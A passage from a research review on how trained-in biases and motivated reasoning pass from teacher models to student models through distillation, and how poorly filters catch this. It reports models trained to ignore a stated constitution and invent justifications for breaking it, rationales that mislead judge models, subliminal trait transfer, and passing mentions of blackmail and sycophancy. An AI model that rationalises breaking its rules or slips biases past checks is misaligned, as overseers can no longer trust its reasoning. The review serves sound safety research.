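Experiments with a planted bias cannot show how often teachers pick up biases that nobody planted. A planted bias is also likely to be stronger and simpler than an accidental one. The training that plants it may change other traits that the student would copy too, such as how long the rationales are or how confident they sound. A second teacher given the same amount of training towards the opposite preference would share most of these side effects, so it is often a better control than the original model.

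### Planting a preference by reinforcement learning

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, in five ways. They rewarded one version for complying with requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that a model should refuse. They trained two others on choices between a guaranteed middling outcome and a gamble, rewarding one for gambling and the other for caution. They trained the last two on choices between a small reward now and a larger one later, teaching one to take the small reward and the other to wait.

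Training ran for ten rounds on 230 to 238 prompts. In each round the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, each with reasoning followed by an answer. A preference-optimization method called KTO then trained the model to make the highest-scoring responses more likely and the lowest-scoring ones less likely. All five versions usually reached the maximum reward.

The training prompts contained no rule against the rewarded behaviour. Howe and Carroll added one only in the tests, as a "constitution", or list of principles requiring the opposite of what the model had learned. As training went on, every version disregarded its constitution more often. Howe and Carroll use "motivated reasoning" to mean plausible-sounding justifications for breaking the instructions. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and its ratings rose in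 all five settings.

One test question offered two paths at a zen retreat. Path A might lead to hidden treasures or to nothing, while path B was certain to lead to several mindfulness tools. The cautious model had a constitution with the instruction to pick the option with the highest potential reward, but it chose B and argued that the certainty of finding the tools was the highest potential reward. The gambling model had a constitution that favoured guaranteed results, but it chose A, conceding that it might find nothing and deciding that the potential reward was worth the risk.

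Both rationales state a choice before they turn to the principles, partly because Howe and Carroll asked the model what it believed the correct response was before taking it through the constitution. When they left that question out, they found less motivated reasoning, but still a meaningful increase over training. They also mention concurrent work by Chua and colleagues, in which supervised fine-tuning on harmful responses led reasoning models to play down dangerous actions. Reinforcement learning is therefore probably not the only way to create such a teacher.

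Filtering out these rationales before they reach a student may be difficult. With one version of the rating prompt, the small judge missed 20% of the motivated reasoning, and Howe and Carroll needed the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify it. They think the final version produced many false positives. When the constitution favoured gambling, a model that had been through one round of training towards caution still followed the constitution almost 60% of the time, but the judge rated only 45% of the model's rationales as mostly genuine or better. At least one rationale in eight or so was therefore rated suspicious even though the model had followed the constitution. Some of those may deserve the rating, since a model can reach a permitted answer by a bad argument.

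In a few cases the rationale also misled the judge, which was asked whether the model had given the correct response. The judge accepted answers that clearly broke the constitution when it saw them with the reasoning, but rejected the same answers without it. A filter that checks the whole rationale can therefore keep a record that a filter on the answer alone would remove.

Each test set had only 58 to 62 questions, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The rise over ten rounds is much larger than that, but small differences between the five settings could be due to chance.

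### From a motivated teacher to its students

In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, a short post published on the forum LessWrong on 30 November 2026, Koghuashvili (2026) went on to train students on the outputs of a teacher of this kind. The biased teacher was a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to favour gambles, and it sometimes rationalised its choices. The control teacher was the original Qwen3.5-9B. Each teacher wrote three datasets of reasoning and final answers, and each of the six datasets was used to train one student, which also started as Qwen3.5-9B.

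| Dataset | What a student could copy from the biased teacher |
|---|---|
| Dilemmas in which either option was allowed | A preference for gambles and arguments for them, but no broken rules |
| Dilemmas in which a rule required the guaranteed option | Gambles that break the rule, with rationales that excuse them |
| 90% everyday tasks, 10% dilemmas with the same rule | The same excuses, but in at most a tenth of the records |

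Students trained on the biased teacher's responses became motivated reasoners that learned to rationalise breaking a rule. Koghuashvili reports that this can happen even with the first kind of data, in which no answer could break a rule. The transfer also appeared in two other students, Gemma 4 12B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

The result for the first dataset looks strange, since the student learned to excuse something its teacher never did in the training data. Howe and Carroll's experiment suggests a simple explanation. Their models had never seen a constitution in training either, but they learned a preference and began rationalising when a rule conflicted with it. Koghuashvili's student may likewise have inherited only the preference for gambles and produced the excuses by itself once a test prompt forbade gambling.

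Alternatively, the student may have learned a general habit of starting from a conclusion it already likes and arguing for it. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could take the student trained on the first dataset, find an unrelated preference it had before training, such as taking a small reward immediately, and add a rule against it. If the student inherited only the preference for gambles, it should follow this rule about as often as the control teacher's student. If it learned the general habit, it should break the rule more often and give reasons for doing so.

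In practice, the first dataset is the difficult one for a developer to filter. Removing rule-breaking answers would leave it unchanged, because each answer is permissible and comes with a reasonable argument. The bias is visible only in how often the biased teacher picks the gamble compared with the original. A developer who counted the choices would notice the difference, but would first have to think of counting gambles.

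Each of the six combinations of teacher and dataset was used to train only one student. Two runs on the same data can differ by chance, so a modest difference between two students would be weak evidence about which dataset transfers more. The repeats on other models make it unlikely that the transfer itself is due to chance. The control teacher had no extra training, so the results could also reflect a side effect of that training. A teacher trained towards caution, like one of Howe and Carroll's, would show whether the students pick up the particular preference or become worse at following rules after any training of this sort.

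Koghuashvili concludes that researchers who want to study motivated reasoning can now produce it by supervised fine-tuning alone, which is simpler than reinforcement learning. Koghuashvili also concludes that a developer who avoids reinforcement learning can still end up with a model that uses motivated reasoning if its teacher was trained with reinforcement learning.

### Subliminal learning as another route

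A student might also acquire its teacher's preference through subliminal learning, in which it picks up the preference from unrelated text, provided that both models started from the same weights. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) list subliminal learning among seven hypotheses for why removing suspicious records so often fails to remove a trait. They also encountered this problem when they studied traits that Google's Gemini had inherited from a teacher.

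A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how a student can acquire a teacher's bias from unrelated training data. Suppose the model's output on arithmetic questions is $a+b$ and its preference for gambles is $b$. Both weights start at 0 in the base model. Training a teacher to prefer gambles moves it to $a=0$, $b=1$, which also changes its arithmetic output from 0 to 1. A student then starts from the base model and learns to match the teacher on arithmetic alone. Both weights affect that output equally, so gradient descent raises them together until the student reaches $a=0.5$, $b=0.5$. The student now matches the teacher's arithmetic output exactly and has also acquired half of its preference for gambles.

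The same reasoning holds for a large network, at least for small changes. Let $\theta_0$ be the base model's weights and $\theta_0+d$ the teacher's. For a prompt $x$, let $J_x$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs change as the weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about $J_x d$. A student that starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference moves its weights by $\eta J_x^\top J_x d$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the direction of the teacher is

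$$d^\top\left(\eta J_x^\top J_x d\right) = \eta\,\lVert J_x d\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The overlap is never negative, whatever the prompt is about. Imitating the teacher on any text therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst neither towards nor away from them. How much of a particular trait the student picks up depends on whether the weights behind that trait also affect the outputs in the training data. If arithmetic in the toy model depended only on $a$, training on arithmetic would not increase the student's preference for gambles.

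For rationale distillation, this would mean that a teacher with a position bias could pass some of it on through, for example, maths problems that have no answer options. Neither a correctness filter nor a careful reader could then identify examples to remove.

The argument requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. In a student from another model family, the weights that affect arithmetic have no particular connection with the weights that made the teacher favor gambles. Switching to such a student is therefore a useful test. If the new student still acquires the trait, something in the text must have carried it. If it doesn't, subliminal learning is the more likely explanation for the original transfer, though the new student may simply learn less from the teacher's writing style.

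Koghuashvili's six main students share their starting weights with the teacher, so their results cannot show whether the bias passed through the content of the text or through subliminal learning. The bias also transferred to Gemma and to the Llama-based model, which suggests that the content carried it, as one would expect from records full of arguments about gambles. Subliminal learning may still add to the effect in the Qwen students. Comparing the size of the effect across model families would give a rough estimate of how much it adds, if the students learned equally well from the data.

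### A teacher whose known bias did not pass on

The transfer of a teacher's bias to its student is far from automatic. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) started with an existing bias that is easy to measure. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash avoids or softens answers on topics that are sensitive in China. They trained an American model, GPT-OSS-120B, on DeepSeek's answers to financial reasoning problems, then checked whether the student had begun to censor too.

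The experiment used 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a topic that is sensitive in China with a similar one from elsewhere, such as Tiananmen with Gwangju, or forced labour in Xinjiang with forced labour in the Uzbek cotton harvest. The matching helps distinguish a model that avoids one country's sensitive topics from one that avoids all sensitive topics. The teacher's answer about the Great Leap Forward famine blamed bad weather and mismanaged farming, gave no death toll and praised the government's later commitment to food security. Its answer about the Soviet famine in Ukraine named Stalin and forced collectivisation, and gave a death toll of three to five million.

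Four judge models from four American laboratories scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The gap in the table is the score on the sensitive topic minus the score on its matched topic, averaged over the 76 pairs about core political topics. The averages for the GPT-OSS models cover 73 to 75 pairs because the judges could not score some answers.

| Model | Sensitive topics | Matched topics | Gap |
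|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (the teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by itself | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

The third row is the control for the inheritance formula. This student learned from GPT-OSS's own corrected answers and improved in finance as much as DeepSeek's student did. Subtracting the control's gap from that of DeepSeek's student gives a measured inheritance of −1.65 points, so the comparison provides no evidence that DeepSeek passed on any censorship.

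The other 76 pairs concern politically significant economic events, such as a frozen village bank in Henan paired with the forced losses of depositors in Cyprus. Over all 152 pairs, the teacher's gap was 32.02, and the three GPT-OSS models had gaps between 2.58 and 3.94. By subtraction, the gap on the economic pairs alone was roughly 19 for the teacher and roughly 7 for each GPT-OSS model. Because the untrained GPT-OSS model also had this gap, the 7 points are not evidence that the other two inherited the teacher's bias.

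Yu and colleagues work for CTGT, a company that offers such models to the finance industry, so they have a commercial interest in the result. But they published the prompts, the evaluation code and models, so others can easily check it.

The mechanisms above would also predict the null result. Financial reasoning problems rarely involve anything the teacher would censor, so the text carried little of the bias. The student also came from a different model family, which rules out subliminal transfer. Neither condition holds when someone trains a small DeepSeek model on a larger one's answers about Chinese history. The first condition also usually fails for unstated cues, because a position bias, for example, can appear in every multiple-choice question in a training set, whatever the subject.

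### More bias in the data, and mixed effects

Experimenters can control the amount of bias in training data by planting it in the text instead of the teacher. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to write biased examples and mixed them with real data, so that the biased share was 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. They studied social biases about gender and culture, not biases triggered by cues in a prompt, and the training data were biographies and answers to opinion questions rather than rationales. In most of the experiments, Llama 3.1 8B learned from its own output, so there was no separate teacher.

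The prompts produced six types of bias. Some put a group in a certain context, and others contrasted groups directly. Some named one group attribute, some combined several, and some only implied the group, for example through a person's name. A seventh, "neutral" prompt asked for biographies with no gendered cues. Li and colleagues then tested the trained models on ten tasks:

| Task | Effect of adding biased data |
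|---|---|
| Naming a person's profession from a biography | Accuracy rose for men and fell for women, at every share |
| Recommending a salary | Salaries rose for both sexes, but more for men |
| Recommending whom to hire | More Spanish candidates, especially men, and fewer Arabic ones |
| Detecting misogyny, homophobia and the like | Worse even at small shares, and worse still at larger ones |
| Detecting hate speech and other less related content | Mostly better at shares of 10% and 20% |
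| Writing stories | More negative adjectives for Arabic culture at 20% and 50%, fewer for Spanish culture |

The biased text therefore mainly harmed performance on tasks closely related to the bias. A moderate amount of it helped on less related tasks, perhaps because it added variety to a small training set of about 2,800 examples.

The harm did not always run in the same direction as the skew in the data. Given neutral prompts, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for five of the six professions. Yet the neutral data led to the widest disparities in hiring, where Spanish men gained more than Spanish women. Li and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning brought out associations from Llama's original training. If so, the student already had some of the bias that they describe as inherited.

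When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 89,600 biographies, half of them biased, it recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women, and it chose fewer men for jobs. They suggest that its earlier training for fairness had made it sensitive to gender bias, so it overcorrected in response to the biased text. The same kind of planted data had moved the other student in the opposite direction, so an experiment on one model is a poor guide to another, even when the experimenter controls the data completely.

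When Llama was trained over several rounds, each using half real data and half new biased data, the gap between men's and women's salaries kept widening. Accuracy on the biographies eventually fell for every group, including the men who had gained at first.

The study has no equivalent of an unbiased teacher. Raising the share of biased data also raises the share of model-written text, so comparing against 0% biased data can't separate the effect of the bias from the effect of synthetic text in general. Even the neutral data reflect Llama's default behavior. A cleaner control would have used synthetic biographies balanced by sex and matched in style to the real ones.

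### Planting a cue

The biases in these experiments are risk-seeking or risk aversion, compliance with harmful requests, political censorship and social stereotypes. None is a preference for the first option or for an answer the user suggested. Koghuashvili's result makes it more plausible that a student would inherit such a preference, but there are reasons to expect the effect to differ in size.

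A teacher's bias toward option A gives the student a much weaker signal per record than a bias toward gambles. The bias toward gambles appears throughout the rationale. Praise for the possible gain and arguments that play down the risk may fill a hundred tokens, all of which count in the SFT loss. When the teacher favours option A, the rationale discusses the subject of the question, such as radiators or train timetables, and only the final letter shows the bias directly. However, small models are already sensitive to the position of the options, so a weak signal may be enough to strengthen that tendency.

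Researchers can train a model to follow a simple rule of this sort. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary write-up, describes using reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model to follow rules such as approving every Canadian loan applicant. The researchers wanted to know whether the model would state the rule. The same method could train a teacher to choose the first option on questions it finds hard. Checking the teacher's rationales before training a student on them would show whether they leave the bias unstated.

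Two teachers with opposite biases would make the clearest comparison, as in Howe and Carroll's paired settings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that students choose between two equally good options. Students of a teacher that favours the first option choose it 62% of the time, and students of a teacher that favours the second choose the first 48% of the time. The planted biases account for the 14-point difference, about 7 points each if they are equally strong. The midpoint, 55%, reflects the students' own lean towards the first option, plus anything that training on rationales added.

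Models that judge which of two answers is better would be convenient students for this test, because an experimenter can swap the order of the answers and see whether the verdict changes.

The number of questions matters as well. Take the earlier example of students that follow a cue 45% and 38% of the time. If each rate comes from a separate set of 400 questions, the difference of 7 points has a standard error of

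$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times0.55}{400}+\frac{0.38\times0.62}{400}}\approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 points, which is barely enough to tell it from zero. Using the same questions for both students usually reduces this error. It does nothing about the chance differences between training runs, so each teacher would need several students.

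## Experiments that change how the rationale is written

Planting a preference in a teacher changes both its answers and its arguments. To study the arguments alone, an experimenter can hold the answers fixed and change what the teacher is shown when it writes the rationale. The cleanest version shows it the correct answer. The student's prompt never contains that answer, so its effect on the rationale is a hidden influence, and the student receives no wrong answers. The correct answer differs from a usual cue because it is the best possible evidence. But a teacher given the correct answer is in much the same position as one that has already adopted a user's favourite option, because both write a rationale for a predetermined answer.

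### Reasoning backward from the answer

Developers have given teachers the answer since at least *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which described a "self-taught reasoner" that is its own teacher. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, wrote rationales for a set of training questions and kept those that ended in the correct answer. For each question it got wrong, the experimenters marked the correct answer in the prompt and asked for a rationale again, a step they called "rationalization". They removed the hint from the training record, as if the model had found the answer unaided. They then trained the original GPT-J on both the unaided and the hinted rationales, and repeated the loop with the improved model. Without the hints, questions the model could not solve would never have entered its training data.

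| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trained on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| Accuracy, STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| Accuracy, STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| Share of training questions with a hinted rationale | 8.5% | 0.5% |

Hints seem to have helped on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, though the run with hints also trained on more of the questions (87% against 70%), which may explain part of the gain. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, the hints produced so few extra rationales that the result provides almost no evidence about their effect.

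Zelikman and colleagues noticed that some hinted rationales followed a template, arguing that the answer must have certain properties, that one option has them, and that this option is therefore the answer. They thought this looked more like filling in a form than reasoning. They also warned that poor rationales are common wherever guessing often succeeds, and left filtering them out as an open problem.

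### The same problems with and without the answer

Jungseob Lee and colleagues tested the practice under much tighter control in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, from July 2026. Their teacher, Qwen3-8B, solved the same maths problems under two prompts. The "blind" prompt contained only the problem, while the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only the correct rationales for the 935 problems where both prompts had produced one. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with identical settings, one on each prompt's rationales.

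| Test | Student of blind rationales | Student of answer-conditioned rationales | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science) | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad level) | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |

These are averages over three training runs, with losses computed before rounding. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any training, so training on the blind rationales left its score about the same, and nearly all of the gap comes from the other rationales making the model worse. There was no loss on the easiest MATH-500 problems and a loss of around 20 points on the two hardest levels. AIME has only 60 problems, but the loss was 27 or 28 points in all three runs.

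The damaged student never reached an answer within the token limit on 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. On problems where both finished, it was still 9.5 points less accurate. Its training rationales were about 5,800 characters shorter on average than the other student's, yet it wrote longer ones at test time. To test whether the shorter training texts caused the loss, Lee and colleagues cut each blind rationale to the length of its counterpart and trained another student. That student scored 95.0%, so length does not explain the loss.

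The design resembles the test proposed earlier for distinguishing two accounts of rationales, but it uses the correct answer instead of a cue. The two sets of rationales clearly produced different students, and a correctness filter could not have separated the sets because every rationale in both was correct.

A second comparison kept the answer visible and varied the instruction:

| Instruction to the teacher | Student's MATH-500 accuracy |
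|---|---|
| Answer not shown | 95.1% |
| Answer shown, argue towards it | 78.9% |
| Answer shown, derive first and state it only at the end | 90.7% |
| Answer shown, neutral instruction ("final-check") | 93.7% |
| Answer shown, neutral instruction ("out-of-band") | 94.3% |

Most of the harm therefore comes from instructing the teacher to argue towards the answer, and little comes from letting it see the answer. The harm from seeing the answer may be slightly larger than it appears in the table. The two neutral students were trained with a memory-saving setting, and a blind student trained with that setting scored 96.2% in a single run, which would make the drop from seeing the answer about two points.

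A remark such as "I think it's B" is not a request for an argument, so the 16-point loss probably overstates what an incidental remark would do to a teacher's rationales. A teacher with a strong preference of its own is different, because the gamble-loving teacher described earlier sometimes argued towards its preferred option without being told to.

### The answer-first rate

To see what had changed in the rationales, Lee and colleagues measured how early each one states its final answer. If $\text{pos}_i$ is the point at which rationale $i$ first mentions the answer, as a fraction of its length, the answer-first rate over $n$ rationales is

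$$\text{AFR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{pos}_i < 0.2\right],$$

the share that mention it in the first fifth. The rate was 26.6% for the blind rationales and 47.4% for the answer-conditioned ones. The instruction to derive first gave 36.0%.

A teacher that isn't given the answer still states it early in the rationale about a quarter of the time. Presumably the model solves some problems quickly and spends the rest of the text checking, and some answers are small numbers that appear early by chance. Whether the answer appears early therefore depends partly on the problem, and the next experiment had to account for that.

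Lee and colleagues split the 935 answer-conditioned rationales into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that stated it later or never. They trained one student on each group, and two more on the blind rationales for the same problems.

| Problems | Student of blind rationales | Student of answer-conditioned rationales |
|---|---|---|
| The 438 with an early answer | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| The other 497 | 94.8% | 86.2% |

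The early group's student lost 29.8 points and the other group's student lost 8.6. The 21.2-point difference is the extra harm from the early-answer rationales after allowing for any difference between the two sets of problems. Averaged over three runs, the difference was 16.9 points.

The experimenters then took the 438 early-answer rationales and deleted the line in each that first stated the answer. This removed about 1.4% of the text, and the new student scored 88.8%, recovering most of the loss. Most of the harm therefore came from a short, visible passage, which should make such data easier to filter. The result also counts against the idea that the known answer had affected the student mainly through many small nudges spread over the argument, although the remaining 5-point loss could have come from such nudges.

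The habit also appeared in the rationales the students wrote for MATH-500 without being shown an answer. The rate, measured against each rationale's final answer, was 48.7% for the student trained on answer-conditioned rationales and 36.5% for the student trained on blind ones. On 387 problems that both students and the original model solved, the gap was 9.4 points. But the first student also wrote about 29% more text, so a fifth of its rationale had more room for an answer to appear. With a fixed number of characters instead of a fifth, the gap on those problems fell to between 2.3 and 4.4 points. The evidence that this student inherited the habit is therefore weaker than the evidence that its accuracy suffered.

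That student stated its answer early in 74% of the responses it got wrong and 45% of those it got right. It may have been guessing and then generating a rationale to fit the guess. Hard problems could also produce this pattern in some other way, and the paper doesn't report these figures for the other student.

The rise in the teacher's answer-first rate predicted the student's loss in accuracy. When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight reasoning models, each trained on its own rationales, the correlation between the two was 0.96. Qwen3-1.7B's answer-first rate rose 26 points and its accuracy fell 30, while a Llama-based student of DeepSeek-R1 had no rise and lost about 1 point of accuracy. With eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.99. A developer can measure the rise on a small sample of a teacher's rationales before training anything.

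The loss also appeared when a teacher from another model family wrote the rationales. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 points after training on answer-conditioned rationales from a Nemotron model and 10.2 points after training on those from a GLM model. This rules out subliminal learning, so the text itself must have caused the loss. Mixing in blind rationales reduced the loss, which was 4.0 points in a copy of the STaR recipe where 46% of the records were answer-conditioned.

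### No measurable loss on multiple-choice tests

Lee and colleagues also gave the two Qwen3-8B students multiple-choice questions, and here the loss disappeared.

| Test | Before training | Student of blind rationales | Student of answer-conditioned rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (2,000 questions) | 54.9% | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (198 questions) | 41.9% | 37.6% | 40.2% |

Their explanation is that choosing an option takes little derivation, so a student that is bad at derivation loses little. This is plausible and consistent with STaR's gain on CommonsenseQA. But researchers measure most cue biases with multiple-choice questions, so it matters how far the null result applies.

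Teachers can still rationalise when a question has options. In the swapped-answer test described earlier, from *One Student, Many Teachers*, which used such questions, the teachers followed the wrong answer on 59% of 44 science questions and 63% of 40 biology questions, where chance would give about 14%. The samples are small, but the gap is too wide to be noise.

The result also doesn't show what happens when a student learns from answer-conditioned rationales for multiple-choice questions, because all 935 training problems were maths. *One Student, Many Teachers* comes a little closer to testing this. The biology training data contained no real reasoning, so the experimenters gave a much larger Qwen model each question with its correct answer and asked for a derivation. A teacher tuned on those derivations then raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 32% to an average of 57% over three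 runs. However, no student learned from derivations written without the answer, so the harm, if any, from showing it is unknown.

The more important gap is that accuracy doesn't measure how often a student follows cues. Two students could both get 55% on MMLU, but a user's remark in favour of a wrong option might sway one on 10% of the questions it had right and the other on 30%. MMLU contains no such remarks, so it wouldn't show the difference. A student that names a candidate answer early and then defends it could be especially easy to sway, since a hint supplies the candidate. Lee and colleagues did not test this, but they released the rationales and training settings, so adding hints to the MMLU questions and comparing the two students would be a fairly small job.

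An MMLU accuracy of 55% is oddly low for a model that solves 95% of competition maths problems. If the test gave the models little room to reason, a bad reasoning habit was unlikely to affect their answers.

### When the informed teacher only scores the text

On-policy self-distillation also uses an informed teacher, but that teacher only scores the student's text. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports that more than two hundred works had built on this method by August 2026. A typical prompt gives the teacher the problem and the solution, then asks it to produce its own reasoning. The review cites accuracy losses of up to 17% when developers apply the method to models that already reason at length.

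Much of the teacher's gain from seeing a full solution comes from the final answer. When Hossain and colleagues gave a small model only the answer, its success rate at rescuing failed attempts rose from 37% to 61%, compared with the 77% reported earlier for the full solution. With only the written reasoning and no answer, the rate was 51%. Such a teacher can therefore rely on the answer without following the derivation.

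Steering of this kind doesn't always help. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) looked at about 150 points where an attempt had gone wrong and compared the continuations the student preferred with those preferred by a teacher that had the solution. The teacher's choices raised the success rate from 57% to 63% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but made no reliable difference for models with 4 and 8 billion. Yet the hidden solution altered the teacher's token probabilities, and therefore the training signal, at all three sizes.

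However, the change may have little effect on the student's answers. In *One Student, Many Teachers*, a teacher that saw the correct answer raised its student's science accuracy only from 29.3% to 30.3%. On text the student had written, the teacher's and student's ten most likely next tokens overlapped by at least 85%. When a teacher wrote the whole text itself with a wrong answer in its prompt, it followed that answer more than half the time. The results probably differ because a half-written argument already determines most of what can come next. If so, a cue that only the teacher sees should influence the student less when the teacher scores the student's text than when it writes the rationales, at least early in training, before the drift towards hidden solutions described earlier.

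### What students take from the argument

A slanted argument can only pass on its slant if the student learns from what the argument says. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, found that small students needed surprisingly little of it. Their teacher, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, saw each question with its correct answer and wrote a supporting rationale. The students were three models with about 2 billion parameters or fewer. These are the CommonsenseQA results for GPT-2:

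| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2% |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9% |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.6% |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.6% |

The student performed best when it gave the answer before the rationale, even though it couldn't then use the rationale to find the answer. Scrambling the words of a rationale in this position hardly mattered, and a few well-chosen keywords worked as well as the whole rationale. The text after the answer seems to have taught the student which words go with which answers. Scrambling a rationale placed before the answer greatly hurt performance, because the student then had to produce scrambled text and choose an option based on it. The same pattern appeared with the other two students and on two further datasets.

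These students are tiny by current standards, and today's reasoning models reason before they answer. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) kept that order in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* but made the reasoning false instead of scrambled. They used rules to build short traces. For a question about which of a man's jobs overlapped, the trace named the type of time relation and quoted the relevant fact. In the false version, both parts were wrong but the final answer was right.

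| Student | Test | Answers only | True traces | False traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | CoTemp QA (time relations) | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CoTemp QA | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CoTemp QA | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | MARCO (web searches) | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MARCO | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | bAbI (simple stories) | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
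| Llama 3.2 1B | bAbI | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces are not reliably linked to correct answers. That is fair, but the table doesn't show that truth is irrelevant, since true traces beat false ones in four of the seven rows, including the one with the largest student. False traces did best on CoTemp QA with the small students, which had little need for traces because they learned the task about as well from answers alone. The traces were also two-line templates, too short to include the one-sided weighing of options that a cue might produce in a long rationale.

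The same study compared students trained on DeepSeek-R1's long rationales with students trained on summaries, explanations and rule-built traces. Most students were most accurate when trained on the long rationales, but human readers found these the hardest to follow. A developer who chooses long rationales for accuracy will therefore find it harder to check them for the teacher's bias.

### Better answers with worse reasoning

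A student's answers can also become more accurate while its reasoning gets worse when nobody tampers with the rationales. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a DeepSeek-V3.2 model's solutions to medical exam questions. They split the student's rationales into steps and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge whether each step was factually correct.

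| | Before training | After training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single answer | 72.9% | 76.3% | |
| Accuracy, majority vote of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% | |
| Steps with an error | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |

After training, the student's answers were more accurate but its reasoning was much less accurate, even though the teacher's reasoning contained fewer errors than the student's had before training. The absolute error rates depend on the judge, and other judges found rises of 8 to 20 points. But a clinical expert who labelled 150 steps without knowing their source also found more errors after training (41% against 27%) and very few in the teacher's steps (2%). The reasoning error rate rose from 22% to 38% even on the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training, so keeping only rationales with correct answers would not remove these errors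 from the next student's training data.

Jiang and colleagues suspect that the student learned to write like a medical expert without having the knowledge to get each claim right. Two cases where the effect did not appear support this explanation. Errors did not rise on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with short rationales, and errors fell for Mistral-7B, a weaker student that still had the basics of the subject to learn.

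They also checked whether the student had started to choose its answer first and justify it afterwards. They interrupted its rationales at successive points and measured the probability of each option. After training, the student was less committed to an answer at the start, settled on one slightly later and backtracked a little more often. A student can therefore learn from written rationales without acquiring the answer-first habit, and poor reasoning alone does not show that it is rationalising.

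A teacher might pick the first option whenever two options are close and then write a one-sided case for it. A student that learns little from the content of arguments may never pick up the one-sidedness. But the first option is still the answer too often in its training data, and the student can learn that from the answers alone, just as the students trained on false traces learned the right answers. By the arithmetic given earlier, filtering out wrong answers leaves part of this association in place. Rewriting the rationales to be more balanced would not remove it either, because the answers would stay the same.

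The results from the medical student models also hint at where such a lean would show. Most of the gain in the majority vote came from the 196 questions on which the correct option had been the runner-up before training. The correct option's share of the votes rose by 28 points on those questions and fell slightly on questions where it was already winning. A biased teacher would probably also have its largest effect where the student is undecided, because a small shift in votes can change the winner.

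## Studies of real training pipelines

When nobody has planted a bias, researchers have to notice a trait in a finished model and trace it to the data that caused it. They have done this for four odd behaviors of ordinary models, none of them a position bias: doubting today's date, resorting to blackmail in a test scenario, giving in when a user objects, and avoiding topics that are sensitive in China. These studies are still relevant to unstated cues because they show how a trait moves through ordinary training data and how well a developer can keep it out by deleting examples.

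### Swapping the teacher in Gemini's training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) seems to be the training stage that matters most for Gemini models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash the usual SFT but no later training, such as reinforcement learning. On tests of misalignment, unsafe answers and cheating, and on 50,000 anonymised user prompts, these models behaved much like the released versions. The team warns against assuming the same about other companies' models.

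Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind searched the SFT data for the source of three traits. The clearest case is date confusion, in which Gemini's thinking or answer expresses doubt that the year is 2026. They tested for this with 800 prompts that each asked for a summary of a document dated 2026, using a second model to check each response for such doubt.

Engels and Nanda kept the student and the prompts fixed and changed only the teacher. The student was the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash, and the prompts were 10,000 random ones from the SFT data of OLMo 3, an open model that does not show date confusion after its own SFT. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one set of responses to these prompts. The fourth set was OLMo's original training data, which came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. This is close to the comparison in the inheritance formula, except that every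 teacher is an ordinary model.

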